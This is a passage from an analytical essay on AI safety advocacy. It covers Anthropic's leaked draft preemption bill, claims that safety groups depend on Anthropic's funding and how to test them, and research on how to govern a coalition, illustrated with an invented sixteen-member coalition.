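The draft federal bill in the last row leaked in the autumn of 2026, after Anthropic had shown it to a few congressional offices. The bill, a variation on the FRONTIER Act, would have replaced some state safety laws with federal rules. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended it in a public post. He said the company had held since 2024 that Congress should override state safety laws only in exchange for a very strong federal standard. He added that the draft kept state laws on children, whistleblowers and liability, and he promised to make the override clearer.

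In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz replied that the draft's standard was not very strong. He accepted that a company circulates the bill it is asking for, which may not be its ideal one, but concluded that Anthropic would be fairly content with a compromise he found unacceptable. Calvin objected that it would have been extremely hard for the government to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court, with the support of an independent evaluator.

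Across these positions, Anthropic has readily supported rules that require every large developer to publish safety plans and report incidents, which it was largely doing already. It has been more reluctant to let officials overrule a company's judgement before any harm occurs. A company guarding its commercial interests would behave like this, but so would one that sincerely thought officials did not yet know enough to set good standards. This mix of positions also explains how Sacks can accuse Anthropic of wanting too much regulation while the Center for AI Safety accuses it of wanting too little.

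### Why some groups did not sign

The statement lists only individuals as signers, but many of them run safety groups. The names on its website do not include the leaders of Encode, the Secure AI Project or ARI. In a post that Hashim and colleagues reproduced, Hendrycks wrote that many safety groups had agreed privately but "felt unable to sign without risking relationships or future funding". In his view, Anthropic had "almost, but not entirely, captured the ecosystem" that should hold it to account.

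This is Hendrycks's own claim, and nobody outside his organisation can check it because he named no groups. He could hardly have named them without causing the harm they feared. But he was defending his own campaign, and he has advised xAI, a competitor of Anthropic. Some of the private agreement may also have been weaker than it sounded, because people tend to turn down invitations politely, and "We agree, but we can't sign" is easier to say to a colleague than "we think you're wrong".

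The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86* went further and called Anthropic's leadership "roughly" the sole funder of the AI safety world. That is an exaggeration, because Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute have all funded a good deal of the work. A milder version of the claim is easier to defend, since Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, both invested in Anthropic in 2021.

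There are other good reasons not to sign. The same newsletter mentions a common belief among safety organisations that Anthropic is the most responsible developer. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #85* describes a wider dispute over whether to persuade companies to stop or to make sure that the most responsible ones stay ahead. Somebody who takes the second view would think that attacking Anthropic alone helps its rivals. Groups that work on bills also sometimes need companies' support, and may not want to lose it over a statement that proposes no law. Others may have disliked the pun in the title, or not wanted to be associated with the other signatories.

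The pattern of names fits both explanations. ControlAI and PauseAI want governments to stop companies from building superintelligence, so they have no use for a frontier developer as an ally. Encode and the Secure AI Project campaign for disclosure laws, which are easier to pass with a frontier developer's support. Each group would probably have made the same choice if Anthropic had never given anyone money.

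Earlier petitions also suggest that people hold back from signing for different reasons. *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence* reports that some researchers, mostly outside the leading companies, declined to sign a statement they agreed with. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* mentions an employee of a top AI company who would have signed another statement in 2025 but feared for his career. Its author still warned against assuming that company money determines which side people take.

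Some groups have criticised Anthropic in public. Calvin listed nine complaints, from the company's spending on faster AI research to its draft bill. In October the research group METR, which needs Anthropic's cooperation for some of its work, called the company's risk report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, although it agreed that the current risk was probably low. On November 12 four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic and four other companies over the danger of losing control of AI. These examples can't show how many other organisations kept quiet, or why.

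### How to tell whether a group is dependent

Groups could start by publishing how much of their income comes from each source. The share attributed to an AI company depends on which gifts are counted. Suppose a group has an income of $5 million, of which Anthropic's employees gave $500,000 and a foundation whose main donor owns Anthropic shares gave $2 million. The company's share is 10% if only the employees' gifts count, and 50% if the foundation's grant is included. A group's independence also depends on whether it could replace the money. A group that gets 30% of its income from Anthropic but has other donors waiting is freer than one that gets 15% and would have to close without it.

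A donor that provides a large share of a group's income could apply pressure, but the share doesn't show whether it has. To find out whether money changes what groups ask for, a researcher would have to compare recipients' positions before and after a grant with those of similar groups that received nothing. Suppose that 7 out of 10 future recipients want the government to license auditors, and so do 7 out of 10 other groups. Two years later, 4 of the recipients and 6 of the other groups want this. The grants might explain why support fell by two more groups among the recipients, but with so few groups, chance might explain it just as well.

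This comparison would also miss the effect of donors choosing groups that already agree with them. No recipient would have to change its mind, but groups that disagree may run out of money, so a researcher would also have to examine rejected applications. CAIP closed for lack of funds while it was asking for a licensing system, but its own mistakes make it a poor test of this effect.

Public criticism is easier to measure, but safety groups may criticise OpenAI more than Anthropic simply because they think it behaves worse. A fairer comparison would take occasions when both companies did much the same thing, such as speeding up their research with AI, and count the groups that objected to only one of them. Anthropic's draft bill offers another test. ARI complained in July that the FRONTIER Act might override too many state laws, and ARI's president co-founded Public First, which Anthropic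 funds. If ARI and Public First objected just as strongly to Anthropic's version, that would be good evidence of independence.

Somebody trusted by both sides could test Hendrycks's claim more directly by asking every safety group, in an anonymous survey, whether it agreed with the statement and why its leaders had or hadn't signed. If few groups replied, the question would remain open, but even twenty honest answers would be better evidence than one social media post.

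The best time to start recording the groups' positions is before much more money arrives, so that researchers can compare them with later ones. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, and Leicht warned that only a handful of advocacy groups are ready to receive the new wealth of AI companies' employees. If 1% of a company worth $1.5 trillion went to AI safety over ten years, that would be $1.5 billion a year, nearly twice the $800 million that the former CAIP employee estimated for the whole field.

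## Which structures suit a coalition of AI safety organisations?

New donations on that scale would let safety groups do much more together, and somebody would have to run the joint work. The most widely used theory of how to run such work comes from Provan and Kenis, in *Modes of Network Governance*. They asked how independent organisations can pursue a common goal when none can give the others orders.

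### Three ways to govern a coalition

In the simplest structure, the members decide everything together, with roughly equal power and no separate office. The three sponsors of SB 53 seem to have worked more or less like this. Alternatively, a lead organisation, usually the member with the most resources and standing, can coordinate the main activities and decisions. It may also pay the administrative costs itself.

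Members can also set up a separate administrative body solely to run the coalition. This may be a single coordinator, or an office with a director, staff and a board drawn from the members. The Frontier Model Forum works this way. Mixed structures are also common. In the landmine campaign, for example, a steering group of a few members helped to set the strategy for the rest.

Provan and Kenis proposed that four conditions determine which form works best:

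| Condition | Members decide together | Lead organisation | Separate body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Most members trust one another | Members trust the leader more than one another | Fairly widespread |
| Number of members | Few | Moderate | Moderate to many |
| Agreement on goals | High | Moderately low | Moderately high |
| Need for joint skills | Low | Moderate | High |

How widely trust extends across the membership matters, but the trust need not be deep. A coalition of 14 groups contains 91 pairs, and most of those pairs have to trust each other if the members are to decide together. A lead organisation can manage with 13 relationships, one with each of the other members. A separate body needs a level of trust between these two, because the members have to cooperate in supervising it.

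Provan and Kenis suggested that deciding together works best with fewer than six to eight organisations, a figure they took from research on small groups. In a larger coalition, members either neglect joint problems or spend a lot of time on them. Enthusiasm then fades, and a few members end up doing most of the work and gradually take control.

They thought a lead organisation suits members who agree rather little on goals, because it can make the decisions that members can't settle among themselves. But they doubted such a coalition would last long, and if members agree on almost nothing, there may be no point in having one.

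Joint skills are those the coalition needs as a whole, such as lobbying, fundraising or resolving conflicts. Individual members may lack them. A lead organisation has some, but perhaps not the right ones, and it may be unwilling to pay for skills that mainly benefit others. A separate body can hire people with these skills.

Each form also has a typical weakness. Joint decisions are slow, a lead organisation may steer the coalition towards its own interests, and members may come to see a separate body as bureaucratic. Provan and Kenis expected coalitions to become more centralised over time and rarely to move back, so a coalition that opens an office will probably keep it.

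### How well has the theory held up?

Provan and Kenis offered these ideas as propositions to test, but fifteen years later few people had tested them. In *Modes of network governance revisited*, van den Oord, Kenis and colleagues screened 1,357 articles that cited the theory and kept 184 empirical studies. Only six considered all four conditions, and the reviewers called the evidence on the conditions "small and primarily anecdotal". That evidence partly supported the claim about trust when members decide together, and gave some support to the claims about separate bodies. One study partly contradicted the claims about lead organisations.

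The reviewers also found that studies linked good results to lead organisations and separate bodies more often than to joint decisions. This is weak evidence for centralising, because of the 97 studies that examined only one of the three forms, 85 were about lead organisations or separate bodies, so there were many more chances to find good results for those two. Health and social work was also the most common field, and running a clinic together is different from lobbying. The four conditions are therefore a useful checklist for AI safety groups, but there is little evidence that following it leads to success.

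### Applying the conditions to AI safety groups

A few specialist groups that want to pass one bill meet most of the conditions for deciding together. Besides being few, they agree on the text, and many already know one another. The sponsors of SB 53 fit this description, but so did those of SB 1047, which was vetoed, so a suitable structure is not enough to get a bill signed into law.

The conditions point to different structures for the broad alliance against federal preemption. With more than 130 members, it is large enough to need a separate body to run it. But its members have little history of working together and disagree about most AI policy, which favours a lead organisation. Provan and Kenis predicted that the more a coalition's form conflicts with its circumstances, the less effective it will be. One way to reduce this conflict is to ask less of the members. Demand Progress could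 collect signatures for a letter without governing the signatories, because a letter needs very little trust and almost no joint skill. If the alliance wanted to negotiate a federal law, it would need a steering group with authority to accept or refuse an offer.

A separate body would best suit a dozen or more specialist groups that want to cooperate for years. The groups broadly agree about the risks, and many need the same scarce skills. The body could employ engineers and lawyers for every group to consult, and access to such staff might have helped CAIP. The groups would still have different funders and plans, so they would have to agree on what the body could decide.

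Provan and Kenis noted that organisations with similar purposes may cooperate badly if competition makes them reluctant to share information. Two AI companies could therefore agree entirely about the dangers of their models and still need a neutral body between them.

### Central control with free supporters

A campaign can also centralise some decisions and leave the rest to its supporters. *The Networked Change Report*, by the campaign consultancy NetChange, calls this a "directed-network campaign". A central body controls the money, frames the issue and decides when everyone should act together. Supporters can start local groups, adapt the message to local concerns and choose many of their own tactics. The report's examples include Fight for $15, which sought a higher US minimum wage, and the campaign against the Keystone XL oil pipeline.

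*Behind Today's Breakthrough Advocacy Campaigns*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, describes a study by consultants of 47 campaigns, mostly North American, that had changed company or government policy or shifted public attitudes. The consultants favoured campaigns that had started with few resources. A third of their data came from their own work on campaigns, and the rest from interviews and published accounts.

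This method can't show that the hybrid causes success, because it leaves out the campaigns that lost. If 30 of the 47 winners used the hybrid, but so did 30 of 47 similar losers, the hybrid would have made no difference. The consultants also sorted the campaigns into types partly by how much impact they had, so differences in impact between the types are to be expected. They preferred campaigns with little money, which counted against old, rich organisations such as the National Rifle Association, although they considered those very effective at influencing laws.

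The hybrid is still worth considering for AI safety, because it separates decisions that need to be consistent from those that don't. A central team could write the demand and negotiate with legislators, while local groups decide whether to hold a march or a public meeting. But the coalition might have to answer for people it barely knows, as PauseAI did after the attack on Sam Altman's home. It could reduce this risk by letting local groups use its text but not its name, although that would make its support look smaller.

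### Staff, trust and shared beliefs

The consultancy ORS Impact wrote *Coalition Conditions for Success* (2025) for the Public Welfare Foundation, which was interested in criminal justice. The review draws on 36 articles and reports that coalitions with adequate staff had more satisfied members and did more to build their skills. In one study of 43 coalitions, good leadership was the only condition that was enough by itself for a new coalition to follow its intended model closely. These results favour hiring a coordinator, but a coalition can satisfy its members and follow its model without changing any law.

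ORS Impact's *Factors that Support Coalition Formation* (2025) reports that organisations are more likely to join a coalition if they already trust the other members from earlier work. In Win Without War, an American coalition against the war in Iraq, the contacts of five people explained which organisations took part. Someone whom two organisations both trust can also vouch for each to the other. If this applies to AI, a safety group that wants to work with unions might gain more from hiring a former union organiser than from publishing another policy paper.

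The review relies on Van Dyke and Amos for its discussion of beliefs, so it adds no independent support for their view that loose alliances need less agreement. It also describes a study of regional planning in California, which found that organisations mainly avoided partners with opposing beliefs rather than seeking out those who shared their own. A coalition formed this way may have little reason to stay together once its opponent is gone. The groups that oppose preemption could face this problem if Congress stops trying to override state laws.

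Both reviews warrant some caution. ORS Impact used AI tools to find and summarise the articles. Its staff checked the summaries, but the second review still places a study of Swiss drug policy in Sweden. The reviewers also acknowledged that the research on how coalitions form did not deal with criminal justice, and most of it is at least as far removed from AI policy.

According to the reviews, money can draw a coalition away from its purpose or make its members compete, but they contain no finding about coalitions started by funders. *Coalitions as a Tool for Advocacy* (Ezeofor, Sood and colleagues, 2023) covers funders in more detail, drawing on interviews with foundations and coalition experts, site visits and a literature review. Raynor, one of the researchers, listed among the findings that "Funder-instigated coalitions face obstacles". The Gates Foundation, which funds coalitions, had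 commissioned the work, so the researchers had little reason to invent a result it would not welcome.

A likely explanation is that groups join such a coalition to please the funder, and then do as little as they can. This would be a particular risk in AI safety, where many groups depend on the same few donors. A funder could test for this by asking groups to contribute staff time before it pays for anything. Groups that refuse probably don't want the coalition very much.

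### Rules to agree on at the start

Trust and commitment grow out of the structure that a coalition's leaders and members set up together, according to *Designing Resilient Coalitions*, a synthesis of research from several fields by Zack, Smithson-Stanley and colleagues. For a coalition on AI safety, that means settling at least five questions before the first dispute.

**Who may join?** ORS Impact describes how the priorities of the Global Health Technologies Coalition's members diverged as it grew, until the differences held up its work. People involved recommended agreeing on basic principles early and making new members apply. This is one coalition's account of itself, but the advice is easy to follow. An application could ask a group to accept the main demand in writing and name someone who can make decisions for it. Given the funding problems of AI safety groups, it could also ask applicants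 to disclose any AI company that supplies more than, say, 5% of their income, though this is an inference rather than a finding.

A narrow aim makes it easier to judge who belongs in a coalition. The Center for Effective Philanthropy's *Funders Want Impact. Strong Coalitions Can Deliver It* cites a report that found a "well-defined and relatively narrow focus" was among the strongest predictors of success for Californian higher education coalitions. Among the protest groups Gamson studied, those with a single demand also did better.

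Consensus becomes much harder to reach as a coalition grows. If each member has a 90% chance of accepting a typical proposal, independently of the others, all the members of a five-member coalition will accept it 59% of the time, but all the members of a 14-member coalition will do so only 23% of the time. At least ten of the 14 will accept it 99% of the time. Real members influence one another, so consensus is somewhat easier than these figures imply.

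A majority vote is faster, but it can't make the outvoted members act. *Creative Coalitions*, a handbook by Crisis Action, an organisation that builds coalitions on armed conflicts, recommends instead that members opt in to each action, which goes ahead once enough committed groups have joined. Suppose eight of the 14 groups agree to sign a letter, one refuses and five don't reply. If silence counts as consent, the letter carries 13 names, but a legislator who calls one of the five may find nobody there has read it. Under the opt-in rule, it carries only the names of the eight groups that agreed. The handbook draws on Crisis Action's own experience, and no study has compared the two rules for AI groups.

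**Who may speak?** A lead organisation often becomes the public face of a coalition, and Provan and Kenis warned that other members may then feel left out. Crisis Action advises convenors to stay out of public view, because members will lose trust in a convenor who seeks attention. But if a coalition names no spokesperson, journalists will choose their own, as they did with Freeman's "stars". A sensible compromise is to name two people who may speak for the coalition, but only about texts it has adopted. Everybody else can still speak freely for their own organisation.

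**How can a member leave?** Organisations weigh the loss of independence before they join a coalition, according to ORS Impact, so one that is hard to leave will probably attract fewer members. The coalition could let a member leave at any time by writing to the coordinator, who would remove its name from all future material within a day. Its signature on earlier letters would stand. Its only lasting duty would be to keep the coalition's negotiating plans confidential, because a former member who revealed them could do more damage than an opponent.

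There is very little research on when a coalition should end. Climate Advocacy Lab's *Blueprint for a Multiracial, Cross-Class Climate Movement* (2025) discusses what happens after a coalition's main campaign, but describes that part as "theory-crafting". A fixed end date, with a vote on whether to renew, would counter the inertia that Provan and Kenis expected from formal bodies. The date should not be the day a bill becomes law, since supporters of SB 53 had to defend it against federal preemption within months of its signing. The coalition could close its campaign but keep one or two staff to watch over the law, and decide in advance who gets the money and the contact list.

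### What to offer an AI company

A company can take part in a coalition in several ways, and each has a different cost:

| Status | What the coalition gains | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Full member | Technical knowledge, money and a strong signal of support | Weaker demands, and a rival or opponent who knows its plans |
| Adviser without a vote | Technical knowledge | Advice that favours the company's own products |
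| Funder without a vote | Money | Staff who avoid upsetting the donor, and a loss of credibility |
| Excluded | Independence and a simple message | Mistakes that a company could have pointed out |

A full member can also help the coalition's opponents, as companies in the US Climate Action Partnership could through their trade associations. A coalition could forbid this, but the rule would be hard to enforce because a company can pay a trade association without directing the association's lobbyists.

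A company with advisory status cannot vote, but it can still influence the coalition's debates. The coalition can limit that influence by asking for advice in writing, publishing it, and putting the same questions to a competitor. If one company says that a test takes a week and the other says it takes six months, the coalition at least knows what to investigate. This is an inference from the companies' conflicting interests, and no study has tested it on AI laws.

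The timing of a company's gift may matter as much as its size. Suppose a coalition spends $2 million a year and a company offers it $600,000. If the company pays quarterly, it can stop after a disagreement, and the coalition will have to lay off staff. Paying two years in advance removes that threat, although the staff will still be thinking about the next gift. A low cap on the share of funding that any one company can provide would deal with that problem better, but a poor coalition may not be able to afford to turn the money down.

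A coalition that excludes companies loses less than it seems to, because a company can support a bill without being a member. Anthropic, for example, endorsed SB 53 without being one of its sponsors. One case can't show how often this will happen, and Anthropic was unusually willing to accept regulation.

### An invented coalition of sixteen

Suppose that 14 non-profit groups and two rival AI companies want to work together to share information about dangerous flaws in models, issue a joint statement, and pass a bill that requires outside audits. The non-profits are four research institutes, five lobbying groups, two unions, two parents' groups and a protest group. Company A already pays outside auditors to inspect its models. Company B does not, and would lose customers to A if the bill passed.

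| | Sharing information | Joint statement | Passing the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Four institutes and both companies | Anyone who accepts the text | Three lobbying groups, a union and a parents' group |
| Who runs it | A separate body | A lead organisation | The five members together |
| Decision rule | The sender chooses who sees a report; all six must approve a new member | Each group signs for itself; at least ten non-profits must sign | Four of five on the main points; two of three negotiators on the rest |
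| Role of the companies | Full members | May sign, but can't change the text | Written advice only |
| When it ends | After two years, unless the members renew it | On publication | When the bill passes or fails, apart from a small staff to defend the law |

Any system for sharing information about flaws has to include the companies, since they find many of the flaws and have to repair them. But every additional recipient makes a leak more likely. If each recipient has a 2% chance of leaking a report, the chance that at least one leaks it is 11% with six recipients and 28% with 16. The unions and the protest group don't need to know how to get around a model's safeguards, so they can receive a general summary later.

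A separate body is better suited to running the system, because neither company would want its rival to do so. That body could pass on A's report without revealing which company had found the flaw. Members never have to vote on what is true or what to do about it, so they can disagree about almost everything else. Lawyers would have to make sure A and B discuss only flaws, because antitrust law would not protect a conversation about when to release their next models.

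The joint statement needs as many credible names as possible, but it also has to say something. Suppose that the lead organisation has three drafts:

| Draft | Non-profits that would sign | Companies that would sign |
|---|---|---|
| Developers must have a licence | 8 | None |
| The largest developers must hire outside auditors | 12 | A |
| Developers should take safety seriously | 14 | A and B |

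If all sixteen had to agree, they could publish only the last draft, which would give a legislator no information. Under majority voting, the draft on audits would pass 13 to 3, but it would also carry the names of the three organisations that reject it, and they might leave. If each group signs for itself, the same draft appears with only its 13 supporters' names, and nobody has a reason to complain. The statement should mention that A already pays for audits. Otherwise, legislators would learn from B that the rule would help A, and might then trust the other 12 signatures less.

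The bill needs people who will work on it for a year and can answer quickly. By Provan and Kenis's standard, five groups are few enough to make decisions together. The research institutes stay outside so that legislators can consult them without suspecting them of lobbying. Before the campaign begins, the five members agree not to give up independent auditors or protection for whistleblowers.

In the last week of the session, a legislator offers to support the bill if the maximum fine falls from $10 million to $2 million. The fine is not one of the main points, so two of the three negotiators can accept the offer the same evening. The next day, another legislator wants companies to be able to audit themselves. That would remove a main point, so four of the five members would have to agree. The union and the parents' group refuse, so the coalition keeps its original demand, even if that means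 losing the bill. A body that needed the consent of all sixteen would probably have answered both legislators too late.

Letting the companies join this campaign would be a problem, even if the five non-profits could always outvote them, because the companies would learn what terms the coalition would accept. If B knows that the coalition will settle for a fine of $2 million, its lobbyists have no reason to let legislators offer $3 million. A might also press for a type of audit that only its own auditors can carry out.

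If a single body handled all three tasks, a quarrel over one could also damage the others. If B lost a vote on the bill, it might stop reporting flaws, which would make everyone less safe. The Frontier Model Forum has kept flaw reporting separate from lobbying by not lobbying. Its experience is consistent with this design but doesn't test it, because the Forum has never tried combining the two.

The division of members depends on the assumption that audits would cost B much more than A. If both companies already paid for audits, B would probably sign the statement too, and both might endorse the bill. The five groups would still have good reason to keep their negotiating limits private, because either company could want a lower fine.
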